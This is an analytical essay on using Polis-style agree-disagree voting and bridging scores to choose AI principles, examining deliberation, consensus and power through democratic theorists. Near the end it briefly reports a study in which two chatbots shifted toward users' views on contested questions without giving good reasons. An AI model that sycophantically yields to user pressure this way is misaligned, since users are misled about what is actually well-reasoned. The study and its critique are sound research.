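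One of these came from computational social choice, the field behind justified representation, and aimed to cover all perspectives. The other came from abstract argumentation, which treats a discussion as a network of arguments that can conflict, and aimed to keep the comments within each perspective from contradicting one another. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method of this general kind, which combines votes with relations between arguments to select representative and consistent points of view.

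Participants reported how well the summaries represented their concerns. According to Venkat's abstract, the social-choice algorithm consistently did better than Polis's method on this measure. The abstract does not give the size of the difference, and it reports no such advantage for the argumentation algorithm.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of separate consultations, which also differ in participants and topics. It supports the theoretical case for proportional selection by showing how people respond to the results. But the experiment measured whether people felt represented by a summary, and someone can feel represented by a list that contains comments they would reject as rules. The result does not show that participants would accept the same list as a constitution.

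How well represented people feel by a principle is also a poor guide to how vague it is. A person who reads their own meaning into "The AI should be responsible" may feel well represented until they see how a chatbot applies it. A follow-up trial could ask people to rate a set of principles, show them answers from a model trained on those principles, and then ask them to rate the set again.

### Voting on cases and trade-offs

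An organiser could expose vagueness before training by asking people to vote on cases as well as principles. For example, people who approved "The AI should be respectful" would then vote on whether a chatbot may tell a user that their business plan will fail. Four cases for each of the 75 principles in the public constitution would make 300 items, slightly more than the 275 statements in the original vote. In the median conversation in Gelauff's records, people typically cast about 30 votes in a first session, so each person would vote on only about a tenth of the items.

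Cases have weaknesses too. Small details can change people's verdicts, and someone still has to work out rules from those verdicts, as in OpenAI's 2025 exercise with ranked answers. Voting on both the principle and its cases would leave less of that work to the company.

Votes on trade-offs would address conflicts between principles. Almost everyone can agree that a chatbot should be truthful and kind. A more informative question is whether it should tell a grieving user that an earlier treatment might have saved their relative. The 75 principles form 2,775 pairs, too many to put to the public, but most pairs rarely conflict. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging examples on which the verdict changes with the model or the method of combining principles, so that people can examine them. An organiser could put those examples to a vote.

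The results could then guide later interpretation, much as earlier decisions guide a court. Suppose 90% of each opinion group approves of the rule about respect, but 80% of one group and only 30% of the other would let the chatbot criticise the business plan. The organiser could publish the rule with the cases on which both groups agreed and list the business plan as unresolved. The developer would still have to decide what the chatbot does in that case, but could not attribute the decision to public consensus.

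## Democratic theory: whether agree-disagree voting is deliberation

People who vote on cases and trade-offs give more precise opinions, but they still don't discuss them with anyone. Yet the developers of Polis describe it as a way to scale deliberation. Small and colleagues write that their results show deliberative processes working beyond small groups and in-person meetings. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, also lists Polis among "mass deliberation platforms", but notes that exchanges typically become shallower as more people join.

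Whether agree-disagree voting counts as deliberation affects what a developer can claim about an AI principle. A developer has a stronger reason to adopt a rule if people still support it after hearing the best arguments against it than if they clicked "agree" a few seconds after first reading it.

### What deliberation requires

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that political decisions get their legitimacy from open discussion, in which people try to persuade one another with reasons and no one can settle the matter by rank or power. The political scientist James Fishkin turned a similar ideal into a procedure, the deliberative poll. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, studies balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small moderated groups and then answers the questionnaire again. The result is meant to show what the whole public would think if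 it had the time and information to consider the issue properly.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) describes an online deliberative poll on climate change with nearly 1,000 participants in 104 groups. Software ran the video discussions, limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted people who had not spoken. Nearly 700 others answered the questionnaires without joining the discussions.

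Few political conversations meet this standard, and some theorists use a looser one. Jane Mansbridge argues that "everyday talk" among friends or colleagues can be deliberative to some degree. Robert Goodin goes further and includes "deliberation within", the weighing of arguments in a person's own head. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) applies this idea to software. On these views, a tool can be more or less deliberative, so it makes sense to check Polis against each requirement separately.

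| Requirement | Deliberative poll | Polis |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of reasons | Groups discuss arguments for and against each proposal | No replies, and no reasons attached to votes |
| Information | Briefing materials cover opposing positions | Depends on what the organiser provides |
| Readiness to revise | Participants answer the same questions before and after | Participants normally vote once on each statement |
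| Equal standing | Random sample, with rules for sharing speaking time | Anonymous voting with the same three choices for everyone, but often self-selected participants |

### Polis against the four requirements

Polis does worst on the exchange of reasons. A participant can put a reason into a statement, such as "Chatbots should not diagnose illnesses because they make mistakes". But someone who votes against it may be rejecting the rule or only the reason, so organisers advise participants to put only one idea in each statement. A statement that follows this advice is easier to vote on but usually contains no argument.

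Polis's developers left out replies on purpose. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) compares two explanations by co-founder Colin Megill. In a 2022 interview, he said that most people on social media read and only a few write, whereas voting takes so little effort that everyone can join in. In a 2016 blog post, he wrote that removing replies "gets you a matrix", a table that machines can analyse easily. The explanations are compatible, and both are good reasons to design a survey this way, but neither suggests that people reason better when they can't answer each other.

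Connor argues that Polis redefines consensus as a pattern that software finds in people's votes, rather than something they achieve by talking. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, stopped using Polis after one trial for a similar reason. The software had reported consensus on statements that were unrelated in substance.

That outcome is not inevitable. Connor lists the ten statements with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement in a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Five concern internet or cable service, and most of those are requests for lower prices or more competition. A city council could easily recognise a common demand in them. But nobody had to explain who would pay for a new fibre network, or respond to someone who thought the money should go to roads. De la Rive Box was right that agreement on separate statements does not amount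 to a joint proposal.

Whether voters have good information depends on the organiser. vTaiwan prepared slides on the issues it consulted on, and organisers of a consultation on AI could do the same. Before voting on whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, people could read what it would store and how it could use that information. The voting software does not check whether they have read the material.

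Participants' readiness to revise their views is hard to observe, because those who change their minds during a session usually leave their earlier votes as they were. Sessions are also short, typically about four minutes, which leaves little time to reconsider.

Polis does best on equal standing, at least among those who take part. Nobody can talk over anyone else, and participants don't know whether a professor or a teenager wrote a statement. Face-to-face groups often struggle with this. In a Swiss citizens' committee that Yang and Bachmann studied, one member said that "the stronger voices sometimes had more say". But equality in Habermas's sense also includes the right to question others and receive an answer, which Polis participants don't have.

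### The case for calling it deliberation

The best case for Polis rests on Goodin's idea. Someone who votes on a few dozen statements by strangers will probably meet views that their friends don't hold, and may think about them without feeling the need to defend a position. People who write statements have a reason to consider what the other side could accept, as participants in the Uber consultation did.

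Wording mattered a good deal in that consultation. Small and colleagues report that the anti-Uber group tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Both groups also wanted fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. Part of good discussion is finding a version of a complaint that its targets can accept. In Polis, though, one person may write the hostile version and another the acceptable one without either learning from the other.

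Polis can also show participants a map of opinion groups to consider. Small and colleagues took inspiration from nonviolent communication, a method in which each side acknowledges the other's concerns before looking for common ground. They hypothesised that showing people their own group and its common ground with others would help resolve deadlocked issues. The map might well encourage reflection, but it could also encourage people to vote with their group. The developers recognise the risk of bias and let organisers switch the map off.

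These are advantages over an ordinary opinion poll, which neither lets people write the questions nor shows them how others answered. They amount to a chance to reflect privately, though with only eight or nine seconds per vote, many participants probably don't take it.

### Deliberation across a whole system

Some theorists don't expect any one tool or institution to do everything that deliberation requires. In Habermas's later work, politics has two tracks. Informal discussion in cafés, associations and the media raises problems and arguments, while parliaments, courts and governments make binding decisions and justify them in public. A Polis vote could contribute to the informal track even if it is not itself deliberation.

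In *Conversation Networks*, Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) consider vTaiwan's facilitated conversations as vital as the software. They write that conversations before the vote help people write better and more varied statements, and that meetings afterwards turn the points of agreement into workable proposals. DemocracyNext's *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation with and beyond AI* likewise warns that technology alone cannot scale deliberation. *Conversation Networks* is inconsistent in its terms, however. It calls Polis a "deliberation tool" in one passage, but in another it lists Polis under "collaboration" and uses "deliberation" for video discussion platforms.

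This view is convincing only if the other parts of the system exist and use the results. vTaiwan had public meetings at which officials had to discuss what Polis had found. The 2023 Anthropic project went from the vote to editing and training with no further public discussion, so this view doesn't justify calling it deliberative.

### Mirroring a public or making it reflect

Revel and Pénigaud use two criteria to describe more precisely what Polis achieves. A tool meets the mirror criterion if it helps a public recognise itself and lets individuals feel seen. It meets the reflective criterion if people examine their wishes in light of competing values and reach considered judgments.

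Revel and Pénigaud place ordinary polls, Polis and Community Notes under the mirror criterion alone, and deliberative polls and the Habermas Machine under both criteria. Participants in the Habermas Machine's experiments had no face-to-face discussion, but they criticised a draft statement and received a revised one. Revel and Pénigaud also call Polis "minimally reflective", because people at least consider one another's statements before voting. The difference between the two groups is therefore one of degree, and an organiser could reduce it, for example by asking people to explain a few of their votes and then vote again.

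They next argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, and they give three reasons.

One comes from social choice theory. Suppose seven people rank three proposals, *a*, *b* and *c*. Four prefer *a* to *b* to *c*, two prefer *b* to *c* to *a*, and one prefers *c* to *b* to *a*. If only first choices count, *a* wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, *b* wins by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, and the rankings alone don't determine which is correct.

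Another reason is that people's preferences depend on how and where they are asked. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one makes them answerable to others, and the two can give different results. Finally, theorists disagree about what the will of the people is. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the output of a tool like Polis is at most a "reasonable representation". It responds to real changes in opinion, but as an interpretation it can be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route.

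The argument from voting rules matters less when agreement is broad. If 95% of every opinion group supports a rule against helping with scams, almost any sensible procedure will select it. The choice of procedure matters much more for a rule with 70% support in one group and 55% in another. The argument about context applies in both cases, since different wording or background information might have changed even the 95% support.

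Revel and Pénigaud also warn against using these results as binding decisions. The lack of a procedure-independent will cannot justify this warning by itself, because elections depend on their procedures too and still bind everyone. The warning therefore relies on further arguments:

- People can consent to a procedure only if they understand it. Most voters can follow a count of ballots, but nobody can fully trace how a language model turned thousands of opinions into a summary.
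- Citizens can hold officials responsible for a decision and later remove them, whereas a model cannot answer for its output.
- People might defer to a system they consider wiser than themselves and stop challenging its conclusions.

These objections apply most strongly to summaries written by language models, the paper's main subject. Revel and Pénigaud class Polis as interpretable. Anyone can read its formula, but few participants could explain it, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported opinion groups from the exported votes. A binding Polis vote would therefore be easier to check than a binding AI summary, but much harder than a referendum.

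### Evidence that people change their minds

Researchers have largely not tested whether taking part in Polis changes anyone's views. Small and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no study had examined how the different map settings affect participants' behaviour. Ordinary voting records can't show whether views changed, because they don't measure each person's opinion before and after taking part.

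The evidence for organised discussion is much better. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how language models influence people's views, reviews past deliberative polls and reports that average opinions often shift substantially and participants gain knowledge. Political opponents can also move closer together on complex policy questions, though less so on symbolic questions tied to identity. One of the largest face-to-face polls, America in One Room, brought 523 randomly selected Americans to Dallas in 2019 and used 844 others as a control group, according to PolicyEd, an educational website.

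Brief, anonymous conversation can also reduce polarisation. Bail, Hillygus and Volfovsky randomly assigned some Republicans and Democrats to discuss a contentious issue with a member of the other party on a chat platform. Their views became substantially less polarised than those of people who wrote an essay from the same prompts. Polis users see opposing views, as the chat participants did, but they work alone like the essay writers. The experiment suggests that the conversation itself made a difference, and Polis doesn't include one.

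Yang and Bachmann's ReadTheRoom method adds conversation after the vote. vTaiwan used it at the December 2024 workshop on AI regulation, where 44 people rated divisive statements from Polis before and after discussing them. In the discussion, moderators invited people with different positions to explain their reasons.

On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1% of raters changed their answer. This percentage and the published averages are consistent with 17 of 32 people changing their answer, so about a quarter of the attendees apparently did not rate that statement both times.

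A change of opinion did not always bring agreement. The clearest shift in average opinion that day was towards government action against stereotypes in AI, but attendees still disagreed widely about it afterwards. By the formula printed with the results, the standard deviation of their ratings fell only from about 1.44 to 1.33. An even spread across all five possible answers would have given 1.41.

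Attendees still valued the discussion. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average rating was 1.60 for the statement that it had helped them learn new perspectives, and 1.47 for the statement that combining voting with discussion made the outcome more convincing. They had chosen to come, so they were probably more open to discussion than most people. Some objected to the wording of the statements, which they couldn't change as they could have in a real negotiation. Most importantly, the workshop measured the effect of talking after a Polis vote, not the effect of the vote itself.

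The Swiss committee better illustrates how discussion can change a decision. The city of Winterthur invited 300 people at random, and 37 agreed to distribute money for cultural projects. They first voted online. At a final meeting, the 35 who attended used an algorithm to allocate half of the budget according to those votes and decided on the other half by discussion. Only seven of the 17 projects they chose by discussion would have won that money on votes alone.

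The participants talked first in groups of people who had voted alike and then in mixed groups. The mixed groups' choices followed the online votes more closely, perhaps because members who could not agree began voting with sticky notes. But every participant joined the groups in the same order, so tiredness or earlier discussion could also explain the difference. The sticky notes illustrate an argument Yang and Bachmann take from the theorists Simone Chambers and Mark Warren, that voting helps deliberation by ending it fairly and keeping dissent visible.

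A direct test of Polis would randomly assign people to vote with the map, vote without it, read the same statements without voting, or discuss them in a small group. Researchers would measure everyone's opinions and knowledge before the test and a few weeks after. To separate reflection from conformity, they could also randomize the level of group support people see, as *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023) did with charts about little-known policies. If people followed whichever level they saw, their opinions would have changed without any new argument.

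### What a principle chosen this way can claim

Suppose a developer puts the rule "The AI should say when it is unsure of a medical answer" to a representative sample, and 85% of each opinion group agrees. The developer can say that this wording had broad support at the time. That support is a better basis for a rule than the preferences of the developer's staff, and if the developer decides not to follow the result, it has good reason to explain why. But the developer cannot say that the public considered the drawbacks, such as patients ignoring sound advice because it came with a warning.

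An agree-disagree vote doesn't record why people agreed. Some supporters of a rule about medical diagnosis may want to protect patients, while others may want doctors to keep control of it. These reasons could lead to different answers when the user is a doctor. A developer that explains its principles, as Anthropic does in Claude's 2026 constitution, has to supply the reasons itself, and a vote on the rule does not show support for them.

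A deliberative poll on the same rule might reduce support to 55%. Fishkin would consider the lower figure the better guide, because it reflects what people think once they know more. But most of the chatbot's users would not have taken part and might still hold the original view. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised this objection to deliberative polls in general. Fishkin and colleagues suggest publicising the participants' reasons or bringing many more people into the discussions. A developer drafting an AI principle could publish both percentages with the arguments that changed people's minds, so that users could judge those arguments.

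Revel and Pénigaud want such results to pressure decision-makers without binding them. In a democracy, this leaves the decision with officials whom voters can remove. An AI company has no voters, so a result that doesn't bind it may have no effect, or the company may use it only to justify what it had already planned. Before the vote, the company could promise to adopt each selected principle or publish its reasons for refusing, much as Taiwanese agencies must do for petitions on Join. It would also need to let people challenge the principles later and to answer their objections. The public would then have some influence over the rules but still couldn't replace the people who write them.

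## Democratic theory: the case against aiming at consensus

More discussion would answer the complaint that Polis participants hardly deliberate, but it would not satisfy critics who object to agreement as a goal. Most of these critics wrote about parliaments, protest and public debate, decades before anyone used votes to choose rules for an AI. They mainly argued against Habermas and the American philosopher John Rawls, but their arguments also apply to software that drops a statement because one group rejects it.

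Suppose an employer gives its staff a chatbot, and managers can read the conversations. Eighty workers and 20 managers vote on rules for it, and Polis places them in two opinion groups.

| Statement | Workers who agree (of 80) | Managers who agree (of 20) | Total | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should keep workers' conversations private from their employer | 76 | 2 | 78 | 0.13 |
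| The AI should let employers read workers' conversations | 4 | 18 | 22 | 0.05 |
| The AI should respect the needs of workers and employers | 72 | 18 | 90 | 0.77 |

At the Anthropic project's threshold of 0.723, only the third statement passes. The managers continue to read the conversations, although 78 of the 100 voters wanted them kept private.

### Mouffe: every consensus excludes someone

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, rejects the hope that free and equal citizens could reason their way to an agreement that leaves nobody out. Her argument has three premises:

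1. Citizens who all value liberty and equality still interpret them in conflicting ways, and no argument can reconcile every interpretation.
2. Any decision between those interpretations therefore shuts some of them out.
3. The decision holds because some people have the power to make it hold.

Mouffe concludes that every consensus is a temporary result of power and excludes someone. She therefore argues that democracy should aim to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. This aim is the core of agonism. She still wants some common ground, a "conflictual consensus" in which people share a commitment to liberty and equality but keep fighting over what those words mean.

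The third statement in the example fits Mouffe's description well. Workers may read "respect the needs of workers" as a promise of privacy, while managers read the rest of the sentence as permission to monitor. Mouffe borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that people who share a definition may still disagree about how to apply it. Asking both groups to judge concrete cases would expose the disagreement.

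Her first premise is much less convincing for other rules. A rule against helping with scams disadvantages hardly anyone except scammers, so calling it an exercise of power is true but not very informative. Agonism also excludes people. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe accepts that those who reject the basic conflictual consensus remain enemies and cannot take part in the contest. So exclusion alone can't be a reason to prefer agonism to consensus.

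A better reason not to aim at consensus is that talk of consensus can hide the fact that some options were ruled out. Mouffe says that people who close a debate should take responsibility for the options they rule out instead of hiding behind general principles. An AI developer who explains that a proposal "scored below the threshold" avoids this responsibility, because someone chose the threshold, the formula and the groups.

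Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which the label of common ground is false. If 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve another, max-min agreement ranks the second higher because its lowest approval in either party is 30% rather than 10%. Yet most people in both parties do not support the second statement. An organiser can prevent this error by requiring a minimum level of support in every group, so the example shows a problem with careless use of the score rather than with bridging itself.

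Advocates of bridging can reply that they never wanted to end conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn want bridging to make room for "productive conflict", which brings their goal fairly close to Mouffe's. However, a bridging score depends on approval, so a statement does not score higher for starting a useful argument. In the example, the privacy rule would score 0.13 even if it led managers to examine for the first time why they read the conversations.

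### Agreement for different reasons, or none

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Pluralism* (1993) that a society does not need consensus. People have different experiences and evidence, and it is rational for each to judge by their own, so they can reach different conclusions without anyone having made a mistake. They can also cooperate without agreeing, as long as each can put up with the arrangement.

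Polis has no button for "I disagree, but I could live with it". An organiser could ask that as a separate question, and some managers who want to read the conversations might say they could live with a ban. The answers would need careful interpretation, since people also put up with rules because they see no chance of changing them.

Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same basic political principles for their own reasons. A Catholic might defend freedom of conscience because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because nobody should have to profess a faith. Such a consensus is more stable than a truce, which either side would abandon once it was strong enough to win. Mouffe replies that Rawls's position is not neutral, because his idea of what is "reasonable" already depends on contested values.

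Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to AI in 2020 and suggested human rights as a possible basis for such a consensus. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related argument about norms, that the people concerned can agree on high-level requirements for AI systems without negotiating every detail. This makes agreement easier to reach, but a high-level requirement such as "respect the needs of workers and employers" does not resolve the dispute about privacy.

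A developer cannot treat a cross-group vote as proof of an overlapping consensus. Rawls asked what citizens could reasonably be expected to accept, whereas Polis counts what they do accept, so an unreasonable objection lowers the score as much as a reasonable one. The votes also cannot show whether ninety per cent support in both groups reflects shared principles or a practical compromise.

The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed a more modest kind of agreement in 2006. People who disagree about a decision may still agree that the other side's values are legitimate, that certain factual claims are credible, and that certain options are worth considering. An organiser can test for this with ordinary statements. Both groups might accept "Workers have a legitimate interest in private conversations" and "Employers need a way to investigate leaks of customer data", even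 though the ban fails. The developer would then know that a complete ban and unlimited access each ignore a concern both sides recognise.

Agreement of this kind is compatible with much of the criticism. Scudder (2015) distinguishes critics who give up the ideal of deliberation, such as Mouffe, from others such as the political theorist Iris Marion Young. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy*, Young holds that political cooperation does not require a shared idea of the common good. People need only recognise that their actions affect one another, commit to settling conflicts peacefully, and accept common procedures for doing so.

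### An advantage for existing practice

In the example, both groups have the same power to block a statement, but only the managers benefit from using it. By blocking the privacy rule, they keep their existing access to the conversations. The workers gain nothing by blocking the opposite rule, because the managers can already read the conversations without it.

Aiming at consensus is open to the charge of favouring the status quo because a new rule needs the support of every group, and existing practice continues if no new rule passes. Anyone who likes existing practice therefore only has to vote no.

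Past reforms suggest how serious this can be. Young (2014), in *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa*, the Portuguese translation of an essay on activism, lists the eight-hour day, votes for women and the right to sit in any restaurant among the gains of courageous protest. The protesters believed normal procedures only reinforced the status quo. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends a version of deliberative democracy against Young's essay and raises objections to activism. But even a good discussion leaves the status quo with an advantage if the result still needs everyone's support.

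In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser (1990) recalls that most people once considered domestic violence a private matter between a small number of couples. Feminists who saw it as a public problem were in the minority, and made it a common concern only after long public argument. In the early years, a consultation that kept only statements with support in every group would probably have dropped their demand.

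Fraser's example also shows that conflict can eventually produce broad agreement. The danger is that an organiser measures agreement once and treats the question as closed. Publishing failed proposals and repeating the vote gives supporters of those proposals a chance to persuade others. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that even destructive conflict may drive social change, so reducing it could slow reform.

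This charge applies to every rule that requires agreement across groups, however carefully an organiser uses it. But such a rule can also help the less powerful. If the conversations were already private and the employer wanted access, the workers could use the same veto to keep them private.

With a new technology, existing practice is often whatever the developer or its customer chose first. An organiser can reduce its advantage by putting both the current practice and its alternative to a vote, as in the example. If neither passes, the developer would have to justify the current practice in public instead of keeping it by default. The organiser could also set a temporary rule that favours the weaker party, but the choice of rule would be a political decision that could not be determined from the scores.

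### When the parties are unequal

The second charge is that bridging treats a dispute about power as a difference of opinion, because Polis records an agree vote as +1 whether the voter reads other people's conversations or is someone whose own conversations are read.

Fraser makes the underlying argument about public debate, where participants are supposed to set aside differences in wealth and status and talk as if they were equals. Those differences still affect who speaks, which way of speaking counts as reasonable, and who controls the media, so ignoring them usually helps those who are already ahead. She concludes that people should be suspicious of any consensus about the common good in an unequal society.

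The political scientist Lynn Sanders found support for this view in studies of juries. Women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less often and almost never became foreman. Other jurors were more likely to interrupt or dismiss them. This evidence counts more against the discussions that people want to add to Polis than against its anonymous voting.

Inequality can still affect a Polis consultation before the vote. Some people have less time to take part or find it harder to put a complaint into 140 characters. The organiser also decides which subjects are in scope. Fraser warns that calling an issue technical or managerial can keep it out of public debate. The Anthropic project's moderation rule kept out suggestions about a product's capabilities. A similar rule could exclude the demand for private conversations, since access to transcripts depends partly on how the company builds its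 product.

Moats and Tseng describe how a method can hide a challenge to the organiser. During a Danish consultation on the future of schools, unionised teachers filled the municipality's Facebook page with messages questioning the authority of the process. The researchers running the exercise had asked participants to label their posts with hashtags, and mapped which hashtags appeared together. On the map, the teachers' protest became one small cluster among many, next to requests for better local services. A bridging score could similarly hide a statement such as "The company should not run this consultation", which would probably rank low and be left off the final list.

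Young objects to dismissing a claim of injustice merely because other people disagree with it or resent it. A bridging score cannot avoid this, because every objection lowers the score, whatever the reason behind it. Majority rule has the same weakness. It would have helped the workers, who outnumber the managers, but not five disabled workers whose demand the other 95 people rejected. Her criticism therefore applies to any attempt to settle questions of justice by counting votes. Cross-group rules also let a small privileged group block a large disadvantaged one.

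Agreement across groups can also do harm. Ovadya and Thorburn note that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, so a statement expressing that prejudice would bridge the political divide. They conclude that bridging may need additional constraints. For an AI's rules, this probably means protecting some rights however people vote.

Fraser argues that disadvantaged groups have often benefited from forums of their own, which she calls counterpublics, where they can work out what they want before facing everyone else. She credits feminist forums with terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape", which gave women a way to describe experiences that others had treated as private. She admits that some counterpublics are undemocratic. An organiser could let the workers write statements among themselves before the joint vote, much as the Israeli and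 Palestinian peacebuilders held separate dialogues first. The organiser could also state in the published results which group has power over the other. Polis cannot supply that information, because a worker who votes like a manager joins the managers' group.

### Conflicts left for the AI to settle

The third charge is that selecting principles by agreement hides conflicts while someone else decides them. A chatbot still has to respond to questions that a consensus list leaves open, such as those that depend on the choice between the common good and individual liberty in the Anthropic project.

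Crawford (2016), in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, similarly argues that ranking algorithms in general produce clear winners and hide the contest that produced them. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit voted up a false theory that one of the suspects was a missing student. Anyone who looked only at the votes would have thought the forum agreed, but many users had objected in the same discussion.

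Polis is less vulnerable to this criticism than most rankings because it also identifies the divisive statements. As stated so far, the criticism applies only to careless use, when an organiser hides the conflicts by publishing the top of the ranking alone or presenting it as a complete set of rules.

No selection rule can avoid the need to decide, and this is a difficulty for agonism too. When a manager asks the chatbot for a worker's transcript, the chatbot must either provide it or refuse, and Mouffe's theory does not determine which. Her theory is more useful as a standard for how people should treat the decision afterwards. Someone should take responsibility for it, and the losing side should keep the right and the means to fight it.

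### Ways to keep disagreement in view

Crawford suggests borrowing from Wikipedia, where anyone can read an article's earlier versions and the arguments behind its changes. Readers may learn more from such a record than from a ranking formula. Revel and Pénigaud want summaries of public opinion to report irreconcilable tensions alongside common ground, with the reasons and emotions behind people's views. For the privacy rule, a developer could publish:

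- the exact wording and the vote in each group
- the best arguments from each side, in its own words
- what the chatbot does now, and who benefits from it
- who made that decision, and why
- a date for reviewing it, and what would reopen it sooner

Publishing dissent has risks. The peacebuilders' organisers held back some results to avoid inflaming the conflict, and showing two camps may have hardened opinion in the Uber consultation. Reporting what would change people's votes might do less harm than publishing a map of opposing groups. A report could say, for example, that most managers would accept private conversations if there were an exception for serious investigations.

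A published record also leaves the decision with the developer. Fraser distinguishes "weak publics", which only form opinions, from "strong publics", such as parliaments, which also make decisions. People who vote on a company's AI principles are a weak public unless the company gives them some authority. The company could, for instance, let a panel chosen by lot suspend a disputed rule until the company has answered the losing side's objections.

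Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that representing many values in training is not enough if a chatbot agrees with whoever is talking to it. They want a model to acknowledge the limits of a viewpoint, point out conflicts between values, and change its position in response to reasons rather than pressure. In their small test, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, readily shifted towards the user's view on contested questions but seldom gave good reasons for the change. The test requires someone to judge which changes are "principled", and the team acknowledges that people may disagree about this too.

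A model can respond to a question about the ethics of monitoring staff by showing both sides, but that does not work for a request to hand over a transcript. As models do more tasks on people's behalf, more disagreements will be about what the model does, which a balanced explanation cannot settle.

Developers could also offer several sets of rules. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that no single system can be fair to everyone with a stake in it, and notes that some recent work lets different parties set their own targets. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a design called modular pluralism, in which small language models representing particular communities or values work with a general model. Developers can add another community's model without retraining the general one.

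Separate rules work well when a choice mainly affects the person who makes it, such as whether a chatbot may act as a companion. They help much less in a dispute between people who share a system. The employer could buy a chatbot that keeps conversations private or one that does not, and the workers would have to use whichever it bought.
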